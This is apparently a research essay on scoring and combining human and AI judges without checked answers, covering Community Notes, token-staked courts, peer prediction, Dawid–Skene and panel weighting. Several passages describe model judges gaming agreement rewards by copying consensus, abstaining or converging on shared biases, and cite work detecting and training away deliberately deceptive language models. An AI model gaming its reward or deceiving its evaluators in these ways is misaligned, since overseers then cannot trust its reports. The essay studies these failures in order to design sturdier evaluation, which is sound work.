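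The paper's proposed remedy is to give more influence to raters whose ratings are predictable from their own leaning, whether or not they agree with the outcome. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7 percent and the median error by 28 percent. A consistent dissenter keeps their influence under this rule, but someone who marks nearly everything Not Helpful probably does too, because a rater can be predictable without being accurate. The experiment reused old ratings, so it couldn't show how people would respond to the new rule.

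### Does the rule keep out careless and hostile raters?

The case for rewarding agreement is that some raters are careless and others want to do damage. For example, Columbia Journalism Review reports that the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note that had reached Helpful status. The note lost that status about a day later. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

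It is hard to tell from real data whether the filter can cope with such people, because nobody knows which notes deserved to be published. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by simulating 20,000 notes of known helpfulness and 10,750 raters. They matched the pattern of ratings to the real one and ran X's code on the result.

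Some of the simulated raters were saboteurs who voted honestly on poor notes and reversed their usual votes on good ones. When saboteurs made up less than about a tenth of all raters, the filter removed most of them, or they were too few to matter. At around 12 percent, the filter failed because the saboteurs had shifted the consensus, so their votes matched it and they passed. Few notes were published at that level, and all of them were unhelpful.

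Saboteurs who target one side are harder to catch. A rater who is honest about four notes in five and sabotages the fifth can match the consensus 80 percent of the time and stay well above the threshold. In the simulations, a coordinated group of about 20 percent of raters suppressed every helpful note on the targeted side without affecting the other side's notes. When honest raters were polarized or preferred to rate one side's notes, as few as 5 percent could suppress 90 percent of the targeted notes.

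Even without saboteurs, more than 40 percent of helpful notes went unpublished in most of the conditions Truong and colleagues tested. The exact thresholds depend on their assumptions about how people rate, and the 12 percent figure comes from a single simulated dataset per setting. Still, the simulated raters behaved as the algorithm assumes real raters do, which should have improved its results.

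The Telegram episode also shows a gap in the protection against copying. Under the rules Community Notes describes, a rating made after a note has become Helpful usually doesn't affect the rater's score, but it still counts towards the note's status. Followers can therefore vote a note down late, usually without affecting their scores, as long as their earlier ratings were good enough to pass the filter.

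A small group can sway the consensus without sabotage. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) found that about 20 percent of raters supply 80 percent of the ratings, and that the most active raters are more polarized than the rest. When they reran the algorithm with different sets of raters, a note's outcome often depended on a few dozen very active people. Other raters therefore earn impact partly by predicting what those people will think.

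### Courts that pay the majority

Some online dispute courts reward agreement with money. On Kleros, an arbitration service, and UMA, which settles disputed facts for prediction markets, voters stake digital tokens. Those who side with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't lose part of their stake. The designers hope that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to converge on. But if the question is ambiguous, voters profit by choosing whichever reading they expect the others to choose.

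UMA keeps votes secret until voting has closed, which prevents copying, but it weights them by the tokens staked. A holder with 30 percent of the votes needs only 29 percent of the remaining votes to win, and is then paid for agreeing with the majority. Community Notes, by contrast, requires support from people who usually disagree with each other.

In March 2025, UMA's voters settled a bet on the prediction market Polymarket by ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. The two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket conceded that the ruling contradicted its clarification of the question but gave no refunds.

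### Which lessons apply to model judges?

The same precautions against copying apply to a panel of AI judges. A judge that can see the running count, or a verdict already reached on the same case, can earn an agreement reward without reading the answer it is supposed to check. The trainer should collect every report before revealing any, and if a late report can change a verdict, it should also count towards the judge's own record. These rules stop judges from looking up the consensus, but judges can still try to predict it. If Community Notes raters did conform, they did so under rules that already excluded late ratings.

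The incentive to cast safe votes partly carries over to AI panels. Bertani and colleagues suggest that rating a note Not Helpful is an easy way to earn impact, because one obvious flaw justifies it, while a Helpful rating requires checking the note's sources. They offer this to explain a rise in negative ratings. Their data end in September 2022, just as Rating Impact began, so the incentive can't explain most of that rise, but it does exist. A model judge can already earn agreement by always giving the more common verdict, and training that penalises long reasoning would further favour the verdict that needs less checking.

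Avoiding disputed cases is mostly a human problem, because a trainer decides which cases a model judge sees. But model judges would also avoid them if they could abstain. If a judge gains one point for matching the final decision, loses two for a mismatch, and scores zero for abstaining, it does best by abstaining whenever its chance of matching is below two thirds. The panel would then lose votes on its hardest cases.

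Other effects depend on what people want. Contributors care about the right to write notes, their political side and being honest, and they can read an announcement and change their behaviour the same week. A model judge changes only through training. Honesty also limits how far human raters conform. In the formula above, ρ is the weight that people give to their own opinion despite the reward. A judge trained only to agree has nothing in its reward that corresponds to ρ, so the human evidence may well understate how far such a judge would conform. Trainers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which would slow the shift towards conformity, but only by keeping the judge close to its earlier behaviour, whether or not that behaviour fits the evidence in the case.

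## Can judges be scored against each other without rewarding conformity?

Judges rewarded for agreement can earn the full reward by giving the same verdict on every case. Peer prediction, a family of scoring methods from mechanism design, is meant to prevent this. It also compares judges with each other and needs no checked answers, but the score depends on how their reports are statistically related, so matching alone is not enough.

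### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a simple version for crowd workers, who may put little effort into a task. Applied to judges, it gives two judges several cases, with at least one in common. Each earns 1 if they agree on a shared case, and loses 1 if one judge's report on a second case matches the other's report on a third. The expected payment is

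P(agree on the same case) − P(agree on two different cases)

Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and two judges are each right 80 percent of the time, independently. They agree on the same case when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. They agree half the time on two different cases, so honest reporting scores 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Judges who always vote "sound" agree whether the cases are the same or different, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. A judge that ignores the case scores zero on average, whatever the other judge does.

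The correction matters most when flaws are rare. If only 10 percent of answers are flawed, the same honest judges vote "flawed" 26 percent of the time and earn 0.065, while judges who always vote "sound" still earn nothing. Even a 0/1 accuracy reward would favour always voting "sound", which is right 90 percent of the time.

The corrected payment therefore encourages judges to report what they noticed, even if it is probably a false alarm. These reports can help a panel. With these numbers, a single "flawed" vote implies a 31 percent chance of a flaw, but four out of five imply 88 percent. Three out of five still imply only 31 percent, so the operator would need a stricter rule than a simple majority.

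Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, give a short proof that with two possible verdicts and positively correlated judges, no strategy scores higher than honest reporting. The only strategy that scores as high is for both judges to reverse every vote. The judges must not know which cases will be used for the bonus and which for the penalty. If every judge votes on every case, the trainer can average over all pairs of different cases to make the score less noisy.

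Let p be the probability that the other judge votes "flawed" on a particular case, and q its average rate of "flawed" votes. If every case is used equally often for the bonus and the penalty, voting "flawed" instead of "sound" raises the expected bonus by 2p − 1 and the expected penalty by 2q − 1. The net gain is 2(p − q), so training with the corrected reward pushes a judge towards "flawed" when p is above q, whereas rewarding agreement alone does so when p is above one half.

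This removes the incentive to favour whichever verdict is more common overall, but not the incentive to agree with the other judges on a particular case. In case 2 of the running example, D still gains by joining the three judges who wrongly vote "flawed", unless at least 75 percent of the votes cast by judges other than D across all cases are "flawed".

### Scores on a scale

Judges who give scores, for instance from 1 to 5, create a further problem. A judge who would give a 2 knows that the other judge may well give a 1. Both can earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever they think the score should be 1 or 2, but then their reports no longer distinguish between the two.

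To see how common this problem is, Shnayder and colleagues analysed 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Simple corrected agreement is safe only if, when one student gives a grade, a second student grading the same work is less likely than usual to give each of the other grades. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

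Correlated Agreement counts two reports as a match if they are positively correlated, even if they differ. If a 1 and a 2 are positively correlated, they already match, so judges have no reason to merge them. No strategy scores higher than honest reporting, and a judge who ignores the case still scores zero. But the method cannot distinguish two grades with the same pattern of correlations, which occurred in about half of the student questions.

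A trainer who doesn't know the correlations can estimate them from half of the cases and use them to score the other half. The number of cases the proof requires grows with the cube of the number of options, so a ten-point scale needs roughly 125 times as many as a yes-or-no vote.

### Miller's method and the Bayesian truth serum

The original peer-prediction method can score a single case, but the operator has to know more in advance. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced it for settings such as product reviews. Each rater reports only what they observed. The operator uses that report to forecast what another rater will say, then uses a proper scoring rule to pay the first rater according to the forecast's accuracy.

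In their example, half of the products are good. A rater has a good experience 85 percent of the time with a good product and 45 percent of the time with a bad one. Even after a bad experience, a rater should expect the next rater to have a good one with probability 0.54, so a reward for agreement would lead the rater to hide the bad experience.

Under peer prediction, a rater who has had a bad experience does best by reporting it, even though the next rater will probably disagree. If the rater reports the bad experience, the operator forecasts a good experience for the next rater with probability 0.54, which matches the rater's own belief. If the rater reports a good experience instead, the forecast is 0.71. With a logarithmic score, the expected payment is −0.69 for the honest report and −0.75 for the dishonest one.

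This works only if the rater accepts the operator's probabilities. A rater with additional information might distort a report to correct the forecast. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from past ratings and letting raters say if their own beliefs differ, preferably before they see the product.

Later methods avoid the need for a known prior either by eliciting the missing information from the participants or by comparing reports across many similar tasks, as *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains. Drazen Prelec took the first approach in 2004 with the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. The score for an answer, which Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, describe, is

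ln(actual share of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. This rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so they can expect the group to underestimate it. Another part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

This score can favour a minority. In case 2, D and E, who make up 40 percent of the panel, correctly vote "sound". If all five judges had predicted that 25 percent would vote "sound", D and E would each earn ln(0.40/0.25) = +0.47, while A, B and C would each earn ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. But if all five had predicted an even split, D and E would each earn −0.22, while A, B and C would each earn +0.18 despite being wrong.

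The truth serum assumes that respondents share the same prior beliefs, although the operator does not need to know them. According to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, its guarantee also requires an unlimited number of respondents, but later variants work with as few as three.

### What an honest equilibrium promises

In both methods, honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by reporting dishonestly while everyone else is honest. But the others may not be honest, and everyone may score higher by switching to another strategy together. In the product example, honest raters score −0.63 on average, but if they all report a good experience every time, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34.

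Shnayder and colleagues cite a proof that with two raters, two possible reports and a single case, any method that scores raters against each other using only their reports has an equilibrium in which uninformative reports score higher than honest ones. Comparing reports across cases avoids this result, because raters who give the same report on every case score zero.

The evidence on whether people find such equilibria is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues cite earlier work that modeled learning agents and found truthfulness much more stable when it earned a higher reward than the alternatives. This is a reason to train with corrected agreement rather than the original method.

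In these results, "honest" means only that a judge reports its own impression, which may be wrong.

### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models that write long answers. Such answers rarely match word for word, so a separate model, the expert, measures whether one helps to predict another. One participant is the source and another is the target. The expert assigns a probability to the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer, and the source's score is

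log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns ln 2.5 = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns in the two roles. The expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how their answers usually relate. Experts can earn a logarithmic score for their own forecasts, though these experiments did not train them on it.

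The first theorem shows that if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium leaves any of them better off on average. When forecasts are accurate, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one answer reveals about the other. Distorting an answer cannot add information, so it cannot raise the expected score.

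The second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that they are random draws from one population. Let I₀ limit how strongly two answers can be related and L₀ limit how far beliefs can diverge. If the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers, then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by departing from honesty alone.

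A small panel has far too few judges for that guarantee. For the two judges who are right 80 percent of the time, mutual information is only 0.066 and I₀ is 0.45. If their beliefs differ by a factor of at most 1.5 (L₀ = 0.41) and the trainer wants ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 6,600 judges and as many experts. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a panel of five would be.

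### Training and detection results

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used peer prediction to rank answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of higher- and lower-scoring answers, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy.

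The questions came from a collection of 37,079 across 85 subjects, and the scoring used none of the reference answers. Peer prediction with a small expert also did better than training on grades from a conventional model judge, even one with 7 billion parameters. But three of the four participants were honest, so an answer that helped predict the others was usually truthful. The training also mostly restored abilities the model already had, so it doesn't show that peer prediction can teach the model to answer harder questions.

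In the detection experiments, honest and deceptive participants were the same model with different instructions. Conventional judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally improved as the gap grew. The paper attributes this to a weak expert relying more on the source, so that an honest source helps it more and a deceptive one does more damage. The trend also appeared with a model that had learned to mislead through ordinary training on human feedback.

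Other results are less regular. When the participants were two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the honest one outscored the deceptive one on 77 percent of questions with a 1.5-billion-parameter expert, but on only 44 percent with a 3-billion-parameter expert. In another test, with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness depended heavily on the size of the expert or judge:

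| Parameters (billions) | Peer prediction | Conventional judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 0.36 | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 | −0.160 | 0.238 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get higher scores. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some checked answers. The method also worked much better in some fields than others, with a correlation between average score and accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

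The theory does not fully explain the successes with pairs of participants. By Bayes' rule, if one answer makes another 2.5 times as likely, the second also makes the first 2.5 times as likely. An ideal expert that compared two participants only with each other would therefore give them the same score. A real expert must be able to tell the honest one from the deceptive one because of how its forecasts depart from the ideal.

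A run on about 37,000 questions, with two 8-billion-parameter participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, took 20 to 80 GPU-hours. A conventional judge took 10 to 30 GPU-hours to grade one such model. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants, so five participants would require about six times as many comparisons as two.

### When the participants are judges

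Qiu and colleagues scored models that answer questions, not judges that evaluate other models' answers. If judges only vote yes or no, the trainer can count the votes to estimate how they are related, without an expert. But a vote contains much less information than a page of reasoning, so the trainer needs many cases to make this estimate.

The method could score written critiques directly, but the expert would have to see the answer under review. Otherwise a judge could earn credit merely by quoting the answer, since other critiques probably quote it too. The verdict might also have little influence on the score because the reasoning makes up most of the text, so a critique that helps predict the other judges' reasoning could score well despite reaching the wrong verdict.

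Keeping the reports hidden until every judge has voted matters here too. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), showing judges peer context led some to rate the same answer higher and others to rate it lower. A score based on such ratings would partly measure how judges react to one another.

### Biases that judges share

Peer prediction's most serious weakness is that it rewards whatever judges have in common, including their mistakes. Suppose again that half of the answers are flawed and the other judges are right 80 percent of the time. Under corrected agreement, a judge that is always right scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time, with independent errors, scores 0.18, so greater accuracy raises the score. But if the others all make identical mistakes, a judge that makes them too scores 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is more than it would score by always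 being right.

Partial overlap between judges' errors can reverse the incentive. If each judge is right with probability p and mistakes are equally common in both directions, a perfect judge scores lower than a typical one when the correlation between the judges' errors exceeds (2p − 1)/(2p). At p = 0.8, the threshold is 0.375, slightly below the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured on a three-label task. The threshold is lower for less accurate judges.

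Gao and colleagues examine an extreme version, in which judges coordinate on a feature unrelated to quality. If half of the answers are long and every judge votes "flawed" on those, the judges always agree on the same case and agree half the time on different cases, so they score 0.50 without checking quality.

They prove that no peer-prediction method can rule this out if it uses only the judges' reports and no prior information about how those reports should be distributed. Suppose the judges could report either of two features, and the method rewards the first at least as much as the second. In some situation, the operator will want the second, and the method can't detect this because its only information about the features comes from the reports. If the useful feature also takes effort to observe, there are situations in which every judge would be better off reporting the useless one.

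Model judges can do this without coordinating. If they all start with a slight preference for shorter answers, they vote "flawed" on long answers more often than average. The net gain of 2(p − q) then strengthens the preference.

A trainer who suspects that judges are voting by a particular feature, such as length, can correct for it by drawing the penalty cases from answers of similar length. Judges who vote by length then agree on those cases too and earn 1 − 1 = 0, while honest judges still earn 0.18 if length is unrelated to quality. This is consistent with the proof because the trainer is adding outside knowledge. The correction doesn't help with biases nobody has identified.

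Qiu and colleagues tested what happens when deception is common, using groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive members outscored the honest ones once there were at least two of them. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, the honest members did better when one or two were deceptive, and results were mixed with three.

With that small expert, they also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned if it had switched to deception and the others had kept their answers. Honesty scored better overall in all three groups. This is encouraging because a model faces a similar incentive in training. But the deceivers probably invented different falsehoods, whereas judges with a shared bias make the same mistake. The theorems do not cover collusion either.

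Corrected agreement can't get judges to pay attention to the cases again once they have stopped. If the other judges always vote "sound", p equals q on every case, so corrected agreement gives a judge no incentive to change in either direction. Plain agreement would reward the judge for always voting "sound" too.

### Spot checks

Gao and colleagues propose dropping the comparison between judges and having a trusted evaluator check a random share of the cases. A judge's reward depends on its agreement with the evaluator in the checked cases and is a fixed amount in the rest. They prove that this requires no more checks than adding spot checks to any peer-prediction method they examined that needs no prior knowledge of the reports.

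Although peer prediction uses additional information, its payments can reward the wrong behaviour, and the payments on checked cases then have to outweigh them. Suppose a careful judge earns 0.24 on a checked case, a judge voting by length earns nothing, and being careful costs 0.03. If unchecked cases earn a fixed payment, checking one case in eight is enough to cover the cost of care.

If unchecked cases instead use corrected agreement, judges who all vote by length earn 0.50 on each of them, while careful judges earn 0.18. With s for the share of cases checked, careful judging pays at least as well only if

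0.24s + 0.18(1 − s) − 0.03 ≥ 0.50(1 − s)

This requires checking at least 62.5 percent of cases, five times as many as without the peer payments.

The result is less decisive for models. A fixed reward has no effect on the average policy gradient, so spot checks amount to an accuracy reward on a random sample. Training on few checks is noisy, but peer comparisons might reduce the number needed if the judges start out fairly accurate and their errors are mostly independent. The proof does not rule this out, because it concerns protection against bad equilibria.

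Gao and colleagues also describe a compromise that de Alfaro and colleagues developed for student grading. Trusted graders check only the students at the top of a hierarchy, and each layer's reports are used to score the layer below. A panel could have experts check one judge and score the others against that judge. This would save expert time, but the other judges could learn any errors that the experts missed.

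## Should credit change a judge's weight instead of its training?

Budescu and Chen used contribution scores to weight their forecasters rather than train them. Crowdsourcing projects often weight their workers this way, and an operator can do the same with model judges, including commercial models that only their developers can retrain. Weighting is simple when checked answers show which judges are reliable. Without them, the operator has to infer both the correct answers and the judges' reliability from the same votes.

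### Estimating answers and error rates together

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) addressed this problem for patient records, where the true value of an entry may be unavailable. Their method starts with guessed answers, uses them to estimate each observer's error rate, uses those rates to improve the answers, and repeats.

Suppose the five judges have voted on case 2 of the running example, where the answer is sound, and on nine other cases:

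| Cases | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cases | sound | flawed | flawed | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| Three cases | sound | flawed | sound | sound | sound | sound |
| Three cases | flawed | flawed | sound | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| Case 2 | flawed | flawed | flawed | sound | sound | flawed |

The first guess at each answer is the majority verdict. By that standard, D and E are right in nine cases out of ten, and A, B and C in seven.

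The next step re-estimates whether each answer is sound. If a judge is right with probability a, its vote multiplies the odds of its verdict by a/(1 − a), which is 9 for D and E and 7/3 for the others. Assuming half of all answers are flawed, the odds that the answer in case 2 is sound are 9² / (7/3)³ = 6.4, or a probability of 0.86, so the method overturns the majority verdict. In the other nine cases, the majority verdict has a probability of 0.995.

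These probabilities then replace the first guess. The estimated accuracy of D and E rises to 98 percent, and that of A, B and C falls to 61 percent. In the next round, the probability that case 2 is sound reaches 0.999. Further rounds move the estimates for D and E towards 100 percent, which is far too confident after ten cases.

The full method uses only the votes to estimate each judge's rates of missed flaws and false alarms, and the share of answers that are flawed. The votes in case 1 were the same as in case 2, so the method would also overturn the verdict in case 1, where the majority was right.

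### How a bloc passes for a group of experts

Multiplying the odds is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose instead that A, B and C are nearly identical models that are right 60 percent of the time, while D and E err independently and are right 90 percent of the time. For simplicity, let A, B and C always vote alike. Their vote is then always the majority verdict, so the first round estimates their accuracy at 100 percent. D and E each agree with them when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent of cases. The two best judges therefore look little better than coin flips, and further rounds don't change these estimates.

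Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that a method combining verdicts as if judges erred independently can keep getting a fixed share of cases wrong, however large the panel grows. This can happen even if every judge is better than chance and the method knows each judge's exact error rates.

Suppose that 70 percent of judges vote "sound" when an answer is sound. When an answer is flawed, 90 percent vote "flawed" four times out of five, and 90 percent vote "sound" the fifth time. Each judge is right at least 70 percent of the time on both kinds of answer. A method that assumes the judges vote independently treats a 90 percent vote for "sound" as overwhelming evidence that the answer is sound, so it misses one flawed answer in five. But a 90 percent majority in either direction occurs only when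 the answer is flawed, so a method that modelled the dependence between votes would almost never be wrong.

Dawid–Skene's record fits this account. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, and Dawid–Skene beat majority voting by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points when none of them was adversarial. In another simulation, where annotators' error rates depended on the true answer, it led by 8.7 to 10.8 points. The results with real model judges are mixed. On Kohli's main dataset, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7 percent and majority voting scored 72.0. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. Dawid–Skene beat the majority on three datasets, but on two others it scored 55 percent where the majority scored 70. A bloc could produce such a drop, although the paper doesn't identify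 the cause.

The method also needs many cases, because on a five-point scale it has to estimate 25 error rates for each judge. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared aggregation methods by how well their scores correlated with human ratings of summaries. With 1,600 summaries, Dawid–Skene reached a correlation of 0.555 and a plain average reached 0.521. With only 50, the two were nearly equal, at 0.529 and 0.526. Ahn's alternative describes each judge with five numbers, one for how sharply its ratings follow quality and four for the cutoffs between grades, and it still reached 0.550.

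### Weighting methods for model judges

*SkillAggregation* is a method that lets a judge's weight depend on the case. Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025), in *SkillAggregation*, train a small language model to read each case and predict how every judge will vote. The prediction has to pass through a single estimate of the true answer, combined with an estimate of each judge's skill on that kind of case. The method then combines these estimates with the actual votes. With judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was as follows:

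| Task | Majority vote (%) | Dawid–Skene (%) | SkillAggregation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented claims in dialogue (HaluEval) | 76.2 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| Judging whether answers are true (TruthfulQA) | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Predicting human preferences (Chatbot Arena) | 63.9 | 64.7 | 64.4 |

The method learns from the votes alone, but Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled examples to choose its settings and a few labelled examples to identify and remove judges that were near chance. On Chatbot Arena, some weak judges favoured whichever response came first. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results raised the plain majority to 66.3 percent, a larger improvement than any weighting achieved. Correcting a known bias in the judges is probably better than reducing their weight.

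For judges that compare two texts at a time, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, give each text i a quality sᵢ and each judge k a noise level σₖ. The probability that judge k prefers text i to text j is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/σₖ))

Fitting all the comparisons at once yields a single ranking, along with a reliability for each judge. On a standard set of summaries, the ranking's correlation with human ratings was 50.5 (out of 100), compared with 45.2 for averaging the judges' probabilities. Most of this gain came from requiring a single consistent ranking, since the same model reached 49.4 with every judge given the same reliability.

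The estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge contradicted itself, for example by preferring text A to B, B to C and C to A. They correlated less strongly, at 0.72, with the judge's agreement with human ratings. A judge that always prefers the longer text never contradicts itself, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

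CARE is designed for such shared biases. It models each judge's score as depending on the answer's true quality and on hidden factors that affect several judges at once, such as the answer's length. It uses the correlations between judges' scores to separate these common factors from direct links between particular judges, then weights the judges by how strongly their scores follow the quality factor.

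Across six scoring datasets, CARE's error was 5 to 33 percent lower than that of a plain average. The paper's headline figure of 26.8 percent compares CARE with majority voting on one dataset, where a plain average was already much better than majority voting. On yes-or-no and preference tasks, the better of CARE's two versions beat the other methods on five of six datasets. The choice of version matters, though. On one dataset, one version scored 54 percent and the other 70, while majority voting scored 63.

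CARE also has to identify which hidden factor is quality. By default, it picks the one that accounts for most of what the judges have in common. If the judges shared a preference for long answers that was stronger than their shared sense of quality, CARE would treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

Balasubramanian and colleagues instead model how strongly each pair of judges votes together, separately for each true answer. With six judges, this raised accuracy from 82 to 90 percent for relevance, from 72 to 79 for toxicity and from 61 to 68 for summaries, compared with a weighted vote that assumes the judges are independent. These gains are large given Kohli's finding that better aggregation closes little of the gap between a panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve, but most of the methods Kohli tried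 assume independence.

Human labels can also set the weights directly. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to weight six fixed judges differently on each case. The average correlation with human scores rose from 0.304 with equal weights to 0.383. Fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors reached 0.341, and the network's advantage over them was not statistically significant.

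### Judges that are worse than chance

A judge that is right 30 percent of the time is as informative as one that is right 70 percent of the time, if the operator knows this and reverses its votes. The first judge's log-odds weight is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, and the second's is +0.85. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) builds on this point to argue against keeping only the most accurate judges. If the operator knows exactly how votes relate to the truth, adding a judge can never make the best possible forecast worse, and a judge is useless only if it adds no new information.

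Li tested the idea on four benchmarks with 38 to 174 judges, using half of the labelled cases to set the weights and recalibrate the panel's probability. The full panel had a lower log loss on all four benchmarks than the five most accurate judges did, for example 0.016 against 0.019 on JudgeBench.

These losses are suspiciously low. A forecast on the wrong side of one half has a loss of at least ln 2 = 0.69, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3 percent of the verdicts were wrong. Before recalibration, the same panel was wrong 26 percent of the time, and recalibration only adjusts the panel's combined probability. Recalibration could remove that many errors if the correct response nearly always had the same label in the data, but it would then be learning the label rather than how much to trust the judges. The theoretical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. In practice, Li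 still recommends removing judges that are reliably below chance.

### Training judges on the estimated answers

The estimated answers can also serve as the reference for an accuracy reward. After the first round in the worked example, case 2 has an estimated 0.86 probability of being sound, so a judge could receive 0.86 for voting "sound" and 0.14 for voting "flawed". A majority-vote reward would have given 0 for "sound" and 1 for "flawed". The estimate is a better reference whenever the method has correctly identified the reliable judges, and it also makes the rewards for the two votes closer when a case is doubtful.

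But this reference still comes from the panel. In the example with the bloc, the estimated answer is always the verdict of A, B and C. D matches it 58 percent of the time and would get more credit by always matching it. That would lower D's accuracy from 90 to 60 percent, yet D's estimated reliability would then be high in the next round.

A few checked answers can prevent this. With 50 checked cases, the estimates for the bloc and for D would typically be within about 7 and 4 percentage points of their true accuracies of 60 and 90 percent, so the operator would be very unlikely to confuse them. The log-odds weights would then be 0.41 for each member of the bloc and 2.20 for D, so D would outvote all three. The panel's reweighted vote could then provide reference answers for the many unchecked cases.

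The trainer should also leave a judge's own vote out of the reference answer used to score that judge. Under a simple majority, this made no difference to the average gradient, but it matters when weights are unequal. If one judge has more weight than all the others together, its vote always decides the verdict, so it gets the full reward whatever it does and learns nothing. Scoring it against the other judges' estimate gives it a training signal, although that estimate may be less accurate than the judge itself.

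There is little evidence on how well such training works. The closest evidence is a baseline in Sun and colleagues' experiments, a small model they trained to reproduce the majority verdicts of the 7-to-8-billion-parameter judges. The small model scored 78.8 percent on HaluEval, against 76.2 percent for the majority verdicts, but did slightly worse than them on the other two tasks. Sun and colleagues suggest that the small model already had some ability to do the HaluEval task.

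### Favoured judges learn fastest

Weights also affect training when the judges learn jointly from the panel's result. Let the panel's report be a weighted average, p̄ = Σ wᵢpᵢ, with the squared error (p̄ − y)² as its loss. The gradient for judge i's report is

2wᵢ(p̄ − y)

so it is proportional to the judge's weight. After the second estimate of accuracy in the worked example, the log-odds weights are 3.98 for D and E and 0.46 for A, B and C. If the panel averaged its reports with weights in this ratio, each update would push D and E almost nine times as hard as the others, although A, B and C have more to learn. The same factor appears in JudgeMoE's rule, which averages the logarithms of the judges' probabilities.

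Common optimisers such as Adam rescale updates by their recent size, which largely cancels the effect of a constant weight if each judge has its own parameters. But they can't remove the noise that other judges add to a shared reward. If the reward is the weighted sum of independent, equally variable contributions, judge i's behaviour accounts for wᵢ²/Σwⱼ² of the reward's variance. For A, this is 0.6 percent, compared with 20 percent under equal weights, so A would need about thirty times as many attempts to learn the same thing.

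If the operator keeps updating the weights, the favoured judges can improve faster and so earn still more weight, while the others hardly change. This may do little harm to the current verdict, but it makes the panel depend on a few judges, and a weak judge that more training could have made good stays weak. If the weights favour a bloc, training will also concentrate on that bloc.

Negative weights are worse because they reverse the sign of the judge's gradient, so joint training teaches the judge to give wrong reports more consistently. This improves the panel's verdict but misleads anyone who reads that judge's report by itself. Reversing a judge's votes therefore makes sense only if the judge will not be trained on the panel's result.

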